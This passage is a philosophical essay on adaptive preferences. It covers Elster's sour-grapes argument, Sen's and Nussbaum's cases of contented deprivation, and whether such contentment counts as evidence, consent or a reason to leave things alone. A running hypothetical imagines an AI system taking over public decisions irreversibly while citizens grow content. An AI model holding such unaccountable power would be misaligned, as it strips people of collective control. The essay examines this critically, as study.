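# Adaptive preferences and whether to discount contentment formed under subordination

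## What is an adaptive preference?

An adaptive preference is a preference that a person formed or changed because of which options were open to her. For example, someone who cannot have a thing stops wanting it, or never starts. Philosophers and economists have argued about such preferences since the early 1980s, often with subordinated people in mind. Subordination here means a lasting position in which others hold power over a person or group who cannot check it. Some people in that position say they are content. The dispute is over whether to discount their preferences, which means giving those preferences less weight than their strength alone would justify.

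Suppose a country's parliament hands its main public decisions to an AI system, which sets taxes, runs the hospitals, plans housing and directs the police. No election or court can reverse what it decides. Waiting lists shrink, rents fall and people live longer. Twenty years later a polling firm asks adults whether they miss having a say, and most answer that they do not. They have lost collective control, a population's effective power to make, contest and reverse the decisions that bind all of it. They report acceptance, a willingness to live without that control. Their answer may mean that the handover was good for them, or only that people get used to things.

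### Preferences and the good life

A preference ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a particular agent's comparative evaluation, and in a broad sense the word also covers desires and values. The pollster asked about missing something, which is a feeling rather than a comparison, so anyone who reads a preference into the replies is making an inference. Marta, a respondent who voted for years before the handover, may never feel the lack of a vote and still rank a country with elections above one without, if asked to compare them. Her neighbour may grow wistful every autumn, when the elections used to be held, and yet rank the present arrangement higher.

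On the preference-satisfaction view, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) adds two details that most defenders accept: stronger desires benefit her more when fulfilled and harm her more when frustrated, and a desire is fulfilled when the thing she wants happens, even if she feels nothing. The view is appealing because it is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things she will never care about. It also suited economists, because pleasure is difficult to measure and to compare between people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains, whereas choices seem to reveal preferences.

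Its two main rivals are hedonism and objective-list theory. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person, and not only because she enjoys or wants them. Some writers focus instead on capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something, such as to take part in politics.

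Adaptation is most troubling for the preference-satisfaction view, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that Marta wanted good hospitals with strength 8 and a vote with strength 5. The handover gives her the hospitals and takes away the vote, so her total is 8 − 5 = 3. Over the next few years she stops caring about the vote, and her total rises to 8, though nothing in the country has changed. Then she comes to prefer, with strength 5, that nobody bother her with elections. Her total is now 13, the same as if the country had given the vote back while she still wanted it. The view measures the fit between a person's wants and her world, and it gives no built-in reason to treat a change in her wants differently from a change in the world. Heathwood lists as a still-open objection that a person who adapts successfully is getting everything he wants, yet his situation seems unfortunate,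 and the theory may be unable to explain why.

Heathwood's discussion of changing desires suggests that it would be hard to defend counting Marta's old wish to have a vote against her new indifference. A man wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but comes to dread it as the day approaches. It seems better for him not to go, however long he wanted to, and if that is right, past desires may carry no weight at all.

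Another repair counts only what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. This helps with the *Well-Being* entry's example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood and turns down work as a cook or gardener because he has no conception of either life. Everyone in the country under about thirty-eight is in roughly his position, because they have never voted. But Marta knows what voting was like, and it isn't obvious that more information would make her want it again.

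The rival theories judge well-being by standards that don't change when a person's desires do. If Marta merely stops wanting a vote and enjoys her days no more than before, a hedonist sees no gain. If self-government is on the objective list, she has lost that good however she now feels. Adaptation is still a problem for hedonists, though, because people can come to take real pleasure in narrow lives. The encyclopedia's *Preferences* entry records the complaint that happiness-based views are uncritical of arrangements under which people are happy although oppressed or deprived. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, accordingly treats mental adaptation as a problem for both happiness and desire theories. Objective-list theorists face the opposite complaint, that it is elitist to declare things good for people who neither enjoy nor want them.

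### Five ways to arrive at the same answer

The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, who took it from the fable of a fox that calls the grapes it cannot reach sour. In the book's title chapter, he includes both preferences that change when an option closes and preferences that form in its absence, which covers Marta as well as her children. Authors define the term differently. Elster means a process that happens without the person's knowledge, and Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, includes the same condition in his definition. Others, among them the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, stress lifelong habituation. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences*, uses the term for cases where people perpetuate their own oppression and deprivation or content themselves with it, so harm is part of the idea. In the wide sense, the only requirement is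 that the available options explain the preference.

Elster's unwitting form of adaptation to a lack of options is familiar. A girl learns at sixteen that her parents cannot pay for music college, and by eighteen she is sure that professional musicians lead miserable lives. Colburn's description fits her because her preference is explained by her belief that an option is unavailable, not by the merits of the options she has. The test is whether she would have gone off music if the money had been there. For Marta, the useful comparison would be with people in a country that has equally good hospitals and still holds elections. If they keep caring about their votes and she does not, losing the vote probably explains her indifference. Offering her the vote again is a rougher test, because a habit can outlast the conditions that formed it.

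Learning can look much like preference adaptation from the outside. A man whose car breaks down takes the train for a month, discovers that he likes reading on the way to work, and sells the car after it has been repaired. The breakdown led him to try the train, but he sold the car because of what he learned there. Preferences often depend on beliefs in this way. A person who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities may well stop if she no longer believes that. Perhaps Marta expected the AI system to neglect old people and then watched it look after her mother. If so, proof that someone had forged the hospital statistics ought to weaken her acceptance of the system, whereas it need not if she came to accept the system only because elections had ended.

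Some people change their wants on purpose. A runner with a ruined knee decides to stop wanting to run marathons, joins a swimming club and works at caring about it until she does. Elster calls this character planning, and Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, gives Stoic and Buddhist disciplines as examples that seem perfectly rational. The runner's new preference is adaptive in the wide sense, since her knee explains it, but not in Elster's. Colburn attributes the difference to covert influence, meaning that in adaptation the person is necessarily unaware of the preference's true explanation. Mere lack of awareness is not enough, he points out, because we seldom consciously set out to become hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks those desires suspect. So we would want to know whether Marta can give the real history of her change of heart, including the part that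 the loss of elections played in it.

A tenant with a negligent landlord may tell a friend that she is happy to stay. Her preference for a decent landlord has not changed, but her son would lose his place at school if they moved, so she has made a bargain under constraint. The sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti argued in *Bargaining with Patriarchy* (1988) that women strategize within concrete constraints of this kind, which differ from one form of male dominance to another. People who make such bargains can be well aware of what they are giving up, as in an example from the philosopher Uma Narayan reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. The Sufi Pirzadi women she describes in India live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that this severely limits their education and mobility and makes them dependent on male members of the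 community, but they also name benefits, including a higher standing than other Muslim women.

Whether bargains count as adaptive preferences is disputed. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*, a thesis on the concept, discusses a mother who cannot feed her daughter and sees that the girl's survival depends on marrying a man with money. By the prevailing classification, the mother has an adaptive preference. The thesis rejects this and reserves the term for a psychological trait, as opposed to a choice among few options. Either way, the important question is what she would choose if she had more options. A pollster could ask Marta whether she would take the vote back if the hospitals were certain to stay as good as they are. If she says yes at once, she had been going without the vote to protect the hospitals.

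Finally, the answer may be untrue. A dinner guest praises the fish, but would say otherwise to his wife in the car. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition, in which the preference a person conveys to others differs from the one he would express "in the absence of social pressures". The way to detect it is to remove the pressure, with a secret ballot or an anonymous questionnaire that respondents believe to be anonymous. Across a country, the difference between public and private preferences can be enormous. Lomasky, reviewing Kuran's book, singles out its analysis of the abrupt collapse of the Communist regimes in Eastern Europe. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran remarked that if people wore their preferences on their foreheads, anyone could see that a crowd was about to topple a dynasty.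 Even without fear of prison, Marta may not answer truthfully if her friends think complaining is ungrateful.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. A man might keep quiet at first out of prudence and find ten years later that he no longer has any objections to hide. The explanations can also differ from person to person, so an overall acceptance rate of, say, 70 per cent could reflect all five in any proportion.

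### Evidence, consent and leaving things alone

People also use reports of contentment for different purposes, and a reason to doubt one use may not apply to another.

Reports of contentment most often serve as evidence of how well people live. Khader worries that adaptive preferences make trouble for approaches to development that rely on people's own judgments about what would improve their lives. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely people would be to report contentment if things were going badly. Suppose 80 in 100 citizens would report contentment under a system that served them well. If only 20 in 100 would do so under a system that served them badly, a contented answer is four times as likely in the good case, and we learn a good deal from it. If adaptation raises the 20 to 75, the ratio falls to about 1.07 and we learn almost nothing from the answer, though this would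 not show that people are badly off.

Being content with an arrangement is different from consenting to it. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient without asking, when he could have waited, does not have her consent even if she wakes up pleased. Consent in the ordinary sense is something a person gives, knowing roughly what she is agreeing to and able to refuse. Marta's contentment might be sincere, well informed and excellent evidence that her life is good, but it is not an act of agreement, and her answer to a pollster could not have stopped anything. Some would say that endorsement after the fact still gives a government some legitimacy, but that is a claim about endorsement rather than consent and needs its own argument.

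Contentment can also be a reason to leave things as they are. A man inherits a dark, cluttered house and likes it. His sister may believe that he would be happier with half the furniture gone, and he never agreed to the clutter, but his liking the house as it is still gives her a reason not to clear it out. The *Well-Being* entry points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. Someone can hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and also a strict rule against interfering in their lives for their own good. So a critic could give Marta's answer no weight as evidence, deny that it amounts to consent, and still think it wrong to bring back elections over her objection.

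The five explanations affect these uses differently. A falsified answer is a poor basis for any of them because it misreports what the person wants. A bargain is a harder case. When Marta says she would not swap the present system for the old one, she may be accurately ranking the only two arrangements she thinks she can have. Her statement is weak evidence that she lives well under the one she picked, but it is a strong reason not to take that arrangement away from her unless somebody can also make a better one available.

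## What does the sour-grapes argument show?

Elster first made the argument in an essay for Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), and a slightly different version became the title chapter of his book. Utilitarians hold that the right choice is the one that produces the most total welfare, and many of them accept the preference-satisfaction view of welfare. Elster asks why preferences should settle a choice if people have already adjusted them to the options they expect to have.

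Suppose a farmer fences off his vines and a fox can no longer reach the grapes. (Elster's version has no farmer, but adding one makes someone responsible for the fence.) The farmer is a utilitarian and asks whether the fence makes the fox worse off. It seems not to, because the fox thinks the grapes are sour. But the fox thinks so only because it is convinced that it will never eat them. Elster concludes that it is then "difficult to justify the allocation by reference to his preferences".

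But the farmer could have defended any other fence in the same way. If he had enclosed the raspberries, the fox would have stopped wanting them, and he could have pointed to its indifference again. In his preface to *Sour grapes*, Holton considers the extreme case. If people's preferences adapt without limit, they will be satisfied whatever anyone does, so utilitarianism gives no guidance about what to do.

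The fox is an awkward example, though, because it is mistaken about the grapes, which are not sour. A utilitarian who counts only well-informed preferences could correct the mistake and find that the fox wants grapes after all. Elster grants that the fox misperceives the grapes in the French version of the fable. He needs a fox that knows they are sweet and no longer cares for them. He illustrates the difference with a man who fails to get a promotion he coveted. The man has misread the situation if he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, but his preference has changed if he decides that the top job isn't worth having.

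### Wants that shrink to fit

Elster starts from the fact that it is hard to live with wanting many things one can't have. He suggests that this tension sometimes goes away without the person deciding anything, through what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance, a tendency to bring one's attitudes into line when they clash uncomfortably. The disappointed man comes to despise the top job without setting out to, through a drive that works, in Elster's phrase, behind his back, and he feels better as a result.

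Character planning can bring the same relief by choice. The man might notice that he is miserable, understand why, and rearrange his life to enjoy the leisure that a less prestigious job leaves him. He would then be acting on a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. Elster also expects that adaptation will usually devalue what is out of reach, while character planning will raise the value of what is within reach. In an imperfect marriage, a husband may dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. Adaptation also tends to make people meeker than their circumstances require. These are only tendencies, and Elster says that in general one has to look at how the want formed. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, adds that the contrast between devaluing some options and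 raising the value of others is hard to express in ordinary utility theory, which has no absolute zero. A ranking alone can't distinguish a fox that has come to like grapes less from one that has come to like raspberries more.

Precommitment reverses the causal order of sour grapes, because people deliberately remove their own options to serve a preference they already have. Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast because he already wants to sail past the sirens. Elster observes that some people marry to create a barrier against leaving each other on a whim. If they are still content together years later, the barrier may have worked as intended, or they may now want to stay only because leaving is hard.

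For subordinated people, the contrast with manipulation matters more. Elster quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who suggested that giving others the desires you want them to have is "the supreme exercise of power". Elster doubts that rulers can usually do this on purpose. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but he thinks the subjects adapt because they would find constant frustration intolerable. His model is the historian Paul Veyne's account of classical antiquity, in which subjects come to glorify their rulers after they have submitted. Elster writes that the oppressed may invent an ideology that justifies their oppression, but this does not mean they invented the oppression. If he is right, Marta's acceptance could be a product of her powerlessness even if nobody indoctrinated her, so finding no manipulation in the country's newspapers would not rule that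 out.

### Three criteria

Elster separates adaptation from learning mainly by whether the new preference reverses when the old situation returns. He considers a farm labourer who would rather stay in the country on a low income than move to the city for factory wages. If he moves anyway and comes to prefer the city, he has either found out what city life is like or resigned himself to it. If he then goes back to the country and soon prefers it again, resignation is the better explanation, but if he still prefers the city, he has probably learned something. Elster qualifies this test, because addictions can also be irreversible and people can unlearn things by learning more. Still, the difference matters to a utilitarian, who can reasonably give extra weight to the views of people who have tried both lives. A labourer who prefers whichever place he lives in will endorse either move once he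 has made it, so his preferences don't show which move is better.

Another criterion is freedom to do otherwise. If a person wants to do something and knows that she is free either to do it or not to do it, then necessity cannot have shaped her want. A woman who worships where the law lets her stay at home meets this condition, but one who worships where the law compels it does not, although her devotion may be entirely her own. So meeting the criterion can show that a preference isn't adaptive, but failing it proves nothing. Elster does allow for other evidence in the second woman's favour. If she openly wants many things that the law forbids, her wants evidently don't adjust to the law, which is some reason to believe that her devotion is her own. Similarly, Marta's indifference to elections would be more credible if she complained loudly about other things she had lost in the handover.

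That reasoning supports only probable conclusions about welfare. The fewer options people have, and the less they want beyond them, the more likely it is that their options shaped their wants. Elster thinks we may be suspicious whenever the best thing a person can get is also the best thing she can think of.

Elster tentatively proposes a third criterion for telling when preferences are autonomous, that is, the person's own. When the options open to someone change, none of her strict preferences should reverse. A strict preference may become indifference when options disappear, and indifference may become a strict preference. His example is a man who, while free, ranks being a free civilian above being a prisoner in a concentration camp, and being a prisoner above being a guard. Inside the camp, where he can only be a prisoner or a guard, he ranks guard first, free civilian second and prisoner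 last. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would credit him with "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

By this standard, Marta's preferences are not suspect if she merely stops caring about her vote, but they are if she comes to prefer a country without elections. The condition is useful only once we have ruled out learning, since a driver who discovers that he likes trains has also reversed a ranking, and his new preference is not suspect. A reversal also shows at most that something is wrong with one of the two rankings, not which one. Marta grew up when elections were all that anyone had known, so a defender of the AI system could say that her old attachment to them was the adaptive preference.

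### The Industrial Revolution

Elster's main case against utilitarianism comes from a debate among historians about whether British people became better or worse off between 1750 and 1850. He thinks anyone concerned with welfare must consider what people had come to want, as well as wages, illness, deaths and employment. He compares pre-industrial society, the industrial society that replaced it, and a possible one in which industry brings larger or more widely shared benefits. The numbers below are invented totals of satisfaction that fit his assumptions.

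| | Pre-industrial society | Industrial society | Industrial society with greater benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pre-industrial wants | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| By industrial wants | 2 | 7 | 12 |

Before industry, people live in the society that they rank highest, and their total utility is 10. Industry improves their material conditions but raises their wants even more, so the total falls to 7. They are frustrated because they can now picture a society worth 12 and don't have it. Yet they would not go back, because the old society is worth only 2 when judged by their new wants.

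Elster's ordinal utilitarian, who uses only rankings, cannot say whether industrialisation was an improvement, because the villagers prefer the village and the workers prefer the factory town. A cardinal utilitarian, who adds up amounts of satisfaction, must call it a change for the worse, because satisfaction falls from 10 to 7. Elster finds this unacceptable. He thinks that people whose wants had stayed within the limits of village life have become more autonomous by wanting more, and he denies that the smallest loss of satisfaction must always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. If it did, he argues, we might as well treat social problems with tranquillisers. He agrees with Friedrich Engels that the old life, however cosy, was "not worthy of human beings". He does not claim that frustration is good in itself or that people should want ever more goods, and he accepts that beyond some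 point the pursuit of material welfare becomes an addiction.

Elster also sees a difficulty with the example. *The American Soldier* (1949), a study of the US military, found that soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the services where they had better chances of it. The sociologist Robert Merton's explanation was that frequent promotions inflated everyone's hopes. Industrial workers may have been frustrated for the same reason, and a utilitarian could then refuse to count frustration that rests on a false belief. If that frustration is left out, the total of 7 might rise above 10, and satisfaction and autonomy would not conflict. Elster answers that a moral theory shouldn't depend on such facts, and that even a realistic, modest chance of getting ahead might make people acutely dissatisfied. But he is not fully confident of either reply and admits that "there is a gap in my argument".

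The philosopher Brian Barry, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, thought the comparison unclear. Hardly anyone was alive in both 1750 and 1850. A man of 1850 might say that an ordinary life in 1750 looks tough but would probably have been all right if he had grown up in it, and it is hard to know what to do with that answer. Barry also asked why we should measure satisfaction by the absence of unmet wants. Someone with ten wants, six of them met, is more frustrated than someone with three wants, all of them met, but also has twice as many satisfied wants. If we count satisfied wants, we may not need to appeal to autonomy to judge the workers better off.

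Mongin objects that Elster's villagers have to rank an industrial society that they could not have foreseen. Marta's generation does not have this difficulty, because they have lived both with and without elections. Mongin also points out that Elster's criteria conflict in this case. The workers want more than they can get, which suggests that their wants have not adapted, but they have also reversed the villagers' ranking of the old society and the new one. Elster could reply that the reversal discredits the villagers' ranking, since theirs was the one that matched what was available. This reply seems fair, but it relies on the evidence of unmet wants, so the no-reversal condition adds little.

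In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) extends ordinal comparisons to sequences of changes in which each step looks like an improvement to the person at the time. He proves that, under certain technical conditions, such steps never lead someone with adaptive preferences back to where they started, so situations can be ranked by whether a path of improvements connects them. People who crave whatever they lack, by contrast, can end up worse off through such steps. Elster gives an example, also from von Weizsäcker, of someone with half a unit of one good and one and a half of another. She swaps them for three quarters and a half, then for a quarter and three quarters, then for three eighths and a quarter. Each swap gives her more of what she was shortest of, but she is on her way to having nothing. Ranking by paths doesn't settle the case of the three societies,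 however. The villagers see no improvement in moving to either industrial society and the workers see none in going back, so no path connects the village with the factory town.

### A modest conclusion and a strong one

The fable supports only the conclusion that the satisfaction a restriction has produced cannot by itself justify the restriction. The farmer may have other reasons for his fence. Perhaps the grapes would poison the fox, or his children need them. But he can't cite the fox's indifference to the grapes, because the fox would have become indifferent to whatever he fenced off. This argument assumes only that a reason for one choice should not apply equally to every alternative, so it requires no theory of autonomy and no claim that the fox is badly off. It also gives no reason to press grapes on the fox if the fence is taken down and the fox still prefers raspberries.

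The strong conclusion is that we should discount adapted preferences. Suppose Marta's preference for the country without elections has strength 5, her neighbour's preference for bringing elections back has strength 4, and nobody else is affected. At full weight, Marta's preference prevails. If we count hers at half because it is adaptive, it falls to 2.5 and her neighbour's prevails. To get this result, we need the further premise that a preference's weight depends partly on how the person came to have it, and that unconscious adaptation to a lack of options lowers that weight.

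Elster clearly sympathizes with the first half of that premise. He ends the essay by saying that "ethics needs history", since the difference between a resigned person and a satisfied one may not show in what they now prefer. But his example of the Industrial Revolution supports a slightly different claim, that autonomy is worth having even if it leaves people somewhat less satisfied. We could accept this and still count every preference at full strength. We might fund public debates in which Marta could reconsider elections, because we value her autonomy, and still count her present view at 5 until she changes it. Elster gives no separate argument for reducing the 5 and proposes no discount rate.

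Elster also has no positive account of autonomy. In the essay, he says that he can list many processes that make wants non-autonomous but cannot say with any confidence that all other wants are autonomous. In the book, autonomy is "a mere residual", what remains after we remove the wants shaped by such processes. As Colburn objects, this makes it circular to explain what is wrong with adaptation by saying that it undermines autonomy.

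### The contented fox and the ordinary fox

One early objection is that adapting is good for the fox, because once it stops wanting the grapes it is spared a frustration that would have done it no good. La Fontaine ends his version of the fable by asking whether the fox did not do better than complain, and Elster used those lines as the epigraph to his chapter in *Sour grapes*. Barry asks why, even if nobody chooses to adapt, we should call the process irrational rather than "non-rational but fortunate".

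The modest conclusion survives this easily. If a landlord turns off a lodger's heating and the lodger gets used to the cold, it is good that he no longer shivers, but the landlord still owes him a reason for turning it off. We should also check whether other wants have gone unmet. La Fontaine's fox no longer wants the grapes when it walks away, but it is almost dying of hunger, so it presumably still wants food. Likewise, Marta may not miss her vote but may still want a bus route that the AI system closed and an elected council might have kept. A utilitarian can count the loss of that route in full without discounting her contentment with having no vote.

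The objection weakens the strong conclusion more. Elster's best reply is that adaptation is seldom the only way to get relief. Character planning can remove the frustration without the loss of autonomy, and because it makes people value what they have, it may leave them more satisfied than adaptation would. He also believes that happiness requires wanting somewhat more than one has, and that adaptation tends to reduce wants too far. These are good reasons to hope that people will plan rather than adapt, but weaker reasons to discount the wishes of those who have already adapted. Similarly, we can object to handing out the tranquillisers and still think that a sedated patient's wish for the window seat counts as much as anyone's.

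Barry's other objection is that nearly everyone does what the fox does. Most of us acquire a taste for what we can get and lose it for what we can't, and he sees nothing wrong with that. People in 1850 cared more for knick-knacks and less for poaching than people in 1750, but that doesn't make them irrational. The modest conclusion holds even if adaptive preferences are this common. A woman who loves tea because she grew up where nobody sold coffee has an ordinary adaptive preference in the wide sense, and we have no reason to worry about it unless someone cites it to defend a ban on coffee. But if nearly all preferences are adaptive and we halve the weight of them all, every comparison comes out as before, so discounting requires a reason to single out some of them.

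Elster would answer that he means only preferences that an unconscious drive has shaped to fit the available options, which excludes those formed by learning or deliberate planning. But the tea drinker didn't plan her taste either. Barry suggests that the extra fault in the suspicious cases may be self-delusion, as when a fox believes that ripe grapes are sour. This is plausible for the fable, but it makes the fault a false belief, which a utilitarian can already correct for. It also doesn't cover a fox that knows the grapes are sweet and has stopped caring about them.

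Luc Bovens argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that sour grapes, unlike character planning, leaves a person with incoherent preferences. On Colburn's summary of the view, the fox changes its mind about these particular grapes without rethinking what makes fruit worth eating. It still likes sweet things, so its contempt for the grapes does not fit its other preferences. We can therefore look for this inconsistency in a person's current preferences without knowing how each one formed. Marta, for example, might say that she has no use for elections while insisting on a vote in her choir, her union and her housing association. But a person who had adapted more thoroughly, and had lost interest in having a say anywhere, would show no such inconsistency.

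## What do Sen and Nussbaum conclude from contented deprivation?

If someone has adapted thoroughly, her preferences may be perfectly consistent and give a critic nothing to object to. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum therefore look at the rest of her life. They argue that if she is hungry, ill or beaten, her contentment doesn't show that she is doing well. Their best-known cases are of women and poor villagers in India, and both use these cases to defend the capability approach, a different measure of how people are doing.

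### What people can do and be

In his Stanford lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) proposed judging equality by what people are able to do. Suppose two sisters each own a bicycle and neither ever rides to town. The elder could go but prefers the village. The younger stays because her husband would beat her if she went. Sen calls anything a person does or is a functioning, and the real opportunity to achieve a functioning a capability. Neither sister has the functioning of riding to town, but the elder has the capability. Counting possessions would miss this difference because the bicycles are identical. A questionnaire would also miss it if the younger sister had lost interest in the town and both said they were content.

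Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, gives more basic examples, such as being well nourished, reading and writing, and appearing in public without shame. He includes the capability to be happy but denies that happiness can measure all the others. Deprived people may not know that change is possible, or may have lost hope of it. It then makes sense for them to enjoy small mercies and want only what seems feasible, to avoid disappointment. If we judge them by their happiness or fulfilled desires, they may not look especially disadvantaged. But an underfed person who is content is still underfed, and Sen thinks her contentment is an embarrassment for utilitarians rather than for those who insist that she is deprived.

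Sen's argument applies however a deprived woman came to want so little, whereas Elster distrusts only wants shaped by an unconscious drive. If she had deliberately trained herself not to mind hunger, Elster would call this character planning, but she would still need food. Sen looks at her nutrition instead of discounting her preference. Reducing the preference's strength from 5 to 2.5 would not change how well nourished she is.

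Sen also thinks that a person's low expectations can help to keep her deprived. Members of a household gain by cooperating, but they must divide the gains. He suggests that, other things being equal, a member who values her own well-being less will get a worse deal. Suppose a couple can afford to treat only one of their two bad backs. If the husband complains about his and the wife thinks nothing of hers, they will probably treat his, even if neither intends any injustice. Her stoicism is then part of the reason she is in pain, so it would be odd to cite it as evidence that the arrangement suits her.

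If this is right, a woman's view of her own interests should change when her position does. Sen expects paid work outside the home to give her something to fall back on, make her contribution more visible and perhaps give her a clearer sense of her own welfare. He quotes Zarina Bhatty's study of women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad, most of whom said their families treated them better because they brought in money. His comparison of five world regions in 1980 gives less clear support. In Africa outside the north, women's rate of economic activity was about 65 per cent of men's, and women lived 7 per cent longer than men. In southern Asia the rate was 34 per cent of men's, and women's lives were about 1 per cent shorter. But in northern Africa the rate was only 16 per cent of men's, and women still lived 5 per cent longer. Sen draws no definite conclusion from these figures alone.

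### Who reports being ill?

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed Singur, near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Sen (1992), in *Objectivity and Position*, notes that widows in the survey hardly ever said they were in "indifferent health", whereas widowers very often did. He attributes low reporting of illness among Indian women partly to their lack of schooling and partly to their acceptance of discomfort and illness as normal.

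Sen suggests that the widows felt as bad as the widowers but took their aches to be normal. They may instead have thought that nobody wanted to hear about their aches, or they may have been healthier. Because "indifferent" is a vague word, the answers depend heavily on what people expect of their bodies. The question is therefore quite good for detecting different expectations, but it is a poor way to find out who was ill. To separate the explanations, we would need a doctor to examine the same people.

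Sen uses death rates as a rough check on what people say about their health when he compares Indian states. Life expectancy at birth in Kerala was more than 70 years, against an Indian average of 57, yet Kerala had by far the highest rate of reported illness. People in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh reported very little illness and died at extremely high rates. Christopher Murray and Lincoln Chen found that Americans reported even more illness than Keralites, disease by disease. If we went by what people said, the United States would be the least healthy of these places, and Bihar and Uttar Pradesh would be among the healthiest. Sen's explanation is that Kerala has more schools and clinics. People who see a doctor regularly find out what is wrong with them and get treated, so they report more illness and live longer.

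Later studies of individuals found a different pattern. In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) used national surveys from the 1990s and 2004. They found that the odds of reporting an illness were about 1.5 times as high for Indians with no formal education as for better-educated Indians. In *Morbidity in India since 1944*, Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017) also found more reported illness among disadvantaged people, using a survey from 2014. The pattern isn't uniform, though, as they also cite a study of Kerala in which the highest-spending households were 41 per cent more likely to report illness than the lowest-spending ones.

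These results count against the simple idea that disadvantaged people notice less illness than their better-off neighbours, but they are compatible with the comparison between states. If 20 in 100 schooled people and 30 in 100 unschooled people reported an illness in Kerala, and the figures in Bihar were 6 and 9, the unschooled would report more in both states, and people in Kerala would still report far more than people in Bihar. In that case, having a clinic nearby may matter more than one's own schooling. The unschooled may also be so much sicker that they report more illness even though they overlook more of it.

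Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, could check this more directly because they had both survey answers and medical tests for the same people. Their sample was 1,149 adults aged 45 to 85 in four states. Survey staff measured each person's blood pressure three times and tested their lung function. The answers greatly understated both hypertension and lung disease. A researcher who used them instead of the test results to estimate how either disease affects earnings, for example, would underestimate the effect by more than 80 per cent. The corresponding figure for hypertension in England was 68 per cent, so the problem isn't confined to deprived populations. The survey asked whether a health professional had ever told the respondent that she had the condition, so someone who never sees a doctor can truthfully answer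 no, whether or not she has adapted to her circumstances.

All of this is good evidence that people's reports of their health are a poor measure of it. It is much weaker evidence about their preferences, because a report of good health expresses a belief about a fact. A woman in Bihar may think that everyone her age is short of breath and still strongly prefer to breathe easily. A defender of the preference-satisfaction view can say that she lacks something she prefers and that the questionnaire failed to detect this. The health surveys therefore count against using questionnaires to measure satisfaction, but they don't refute the preference-satisfaction view.

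Another of Sen's cases is closer to contentment with subordination. Researchers who asked rural Indian women about inequality between the sexes typically found no strong sense of it, and some commentators took this as proof that there was none. Yet by his count in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, India had 93 women for every 100 men, compared with 102 in Africa. With the African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women, so the women who had suffered most from the inequality were not alive to be asked about it.

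No statistic plays this role for Marta. If she believes that the AI system has improved the hospitals, we can check her belief against death rates. We can also easily establish that she no longer has any control over public decisions. But she and a critic would disagree about whether losing that control makes her life worse, and death rates can't settle that disagreement.

### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women near Mahabubnagar

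In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum draws on conversations with women in India. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad but something women had to put up with, and it did not occur to her that her husband was violating her rights. She eventually left him, and when Nussbaum wrote about her, she was spending much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

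Jayamma worked at a brick kiln, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children and also did all the housework. She didn't complain about either arrangement because she thought neither could be changed. But Nussbaum says she strongly defended her bodily integrity, so she had not learned to accept everything.

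The third case is a village in a desert area outside Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, where the women were severely malnourished and had no reliable source of clean water. Apparently they were not angry about this, and did not think of themselves as malnourished or their surroundings as unsanitary. After the government sent a consciousness-raising programme, the women began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local authorities. They also kept flies off their food and washed more often. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered immediately, "as if in chorus", that they were cleaner now. She adds that they were happy with the improvements and would not choose to go back.

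Vasanti is a poor example of contentment. She was in pain and thought the pain was bad, and Nussbaum is unsure whether to call her attitude a preference. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes a real change of preference from resignation, in which a person still wants something but no longer treats that desire as a reason for anyone to act. Vasanti seems to have been resigned. Jayamma may have been too, although Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, thinks she was sensibly making the best of very few options.

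The villagers are the clearest case of deprivation without discontent, and by Elster's test their change of mind looks like learning, since they have known both conditions and don't want the old one back. But much of what they learned was factual. They found out that they were malnourished and that dirt was making them ill, so a preference theorist could again say that they had always preferred health. Nussbaum also met them after the programme, so her account of their earlier attitude is a reconstruction, and villagers may well tell a visitor what they think she wants to hear. Their protests to the local government are more convincing than the answer they gave her in chorus, because protesting takes more effort than answering politely.

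### Why information is not enough

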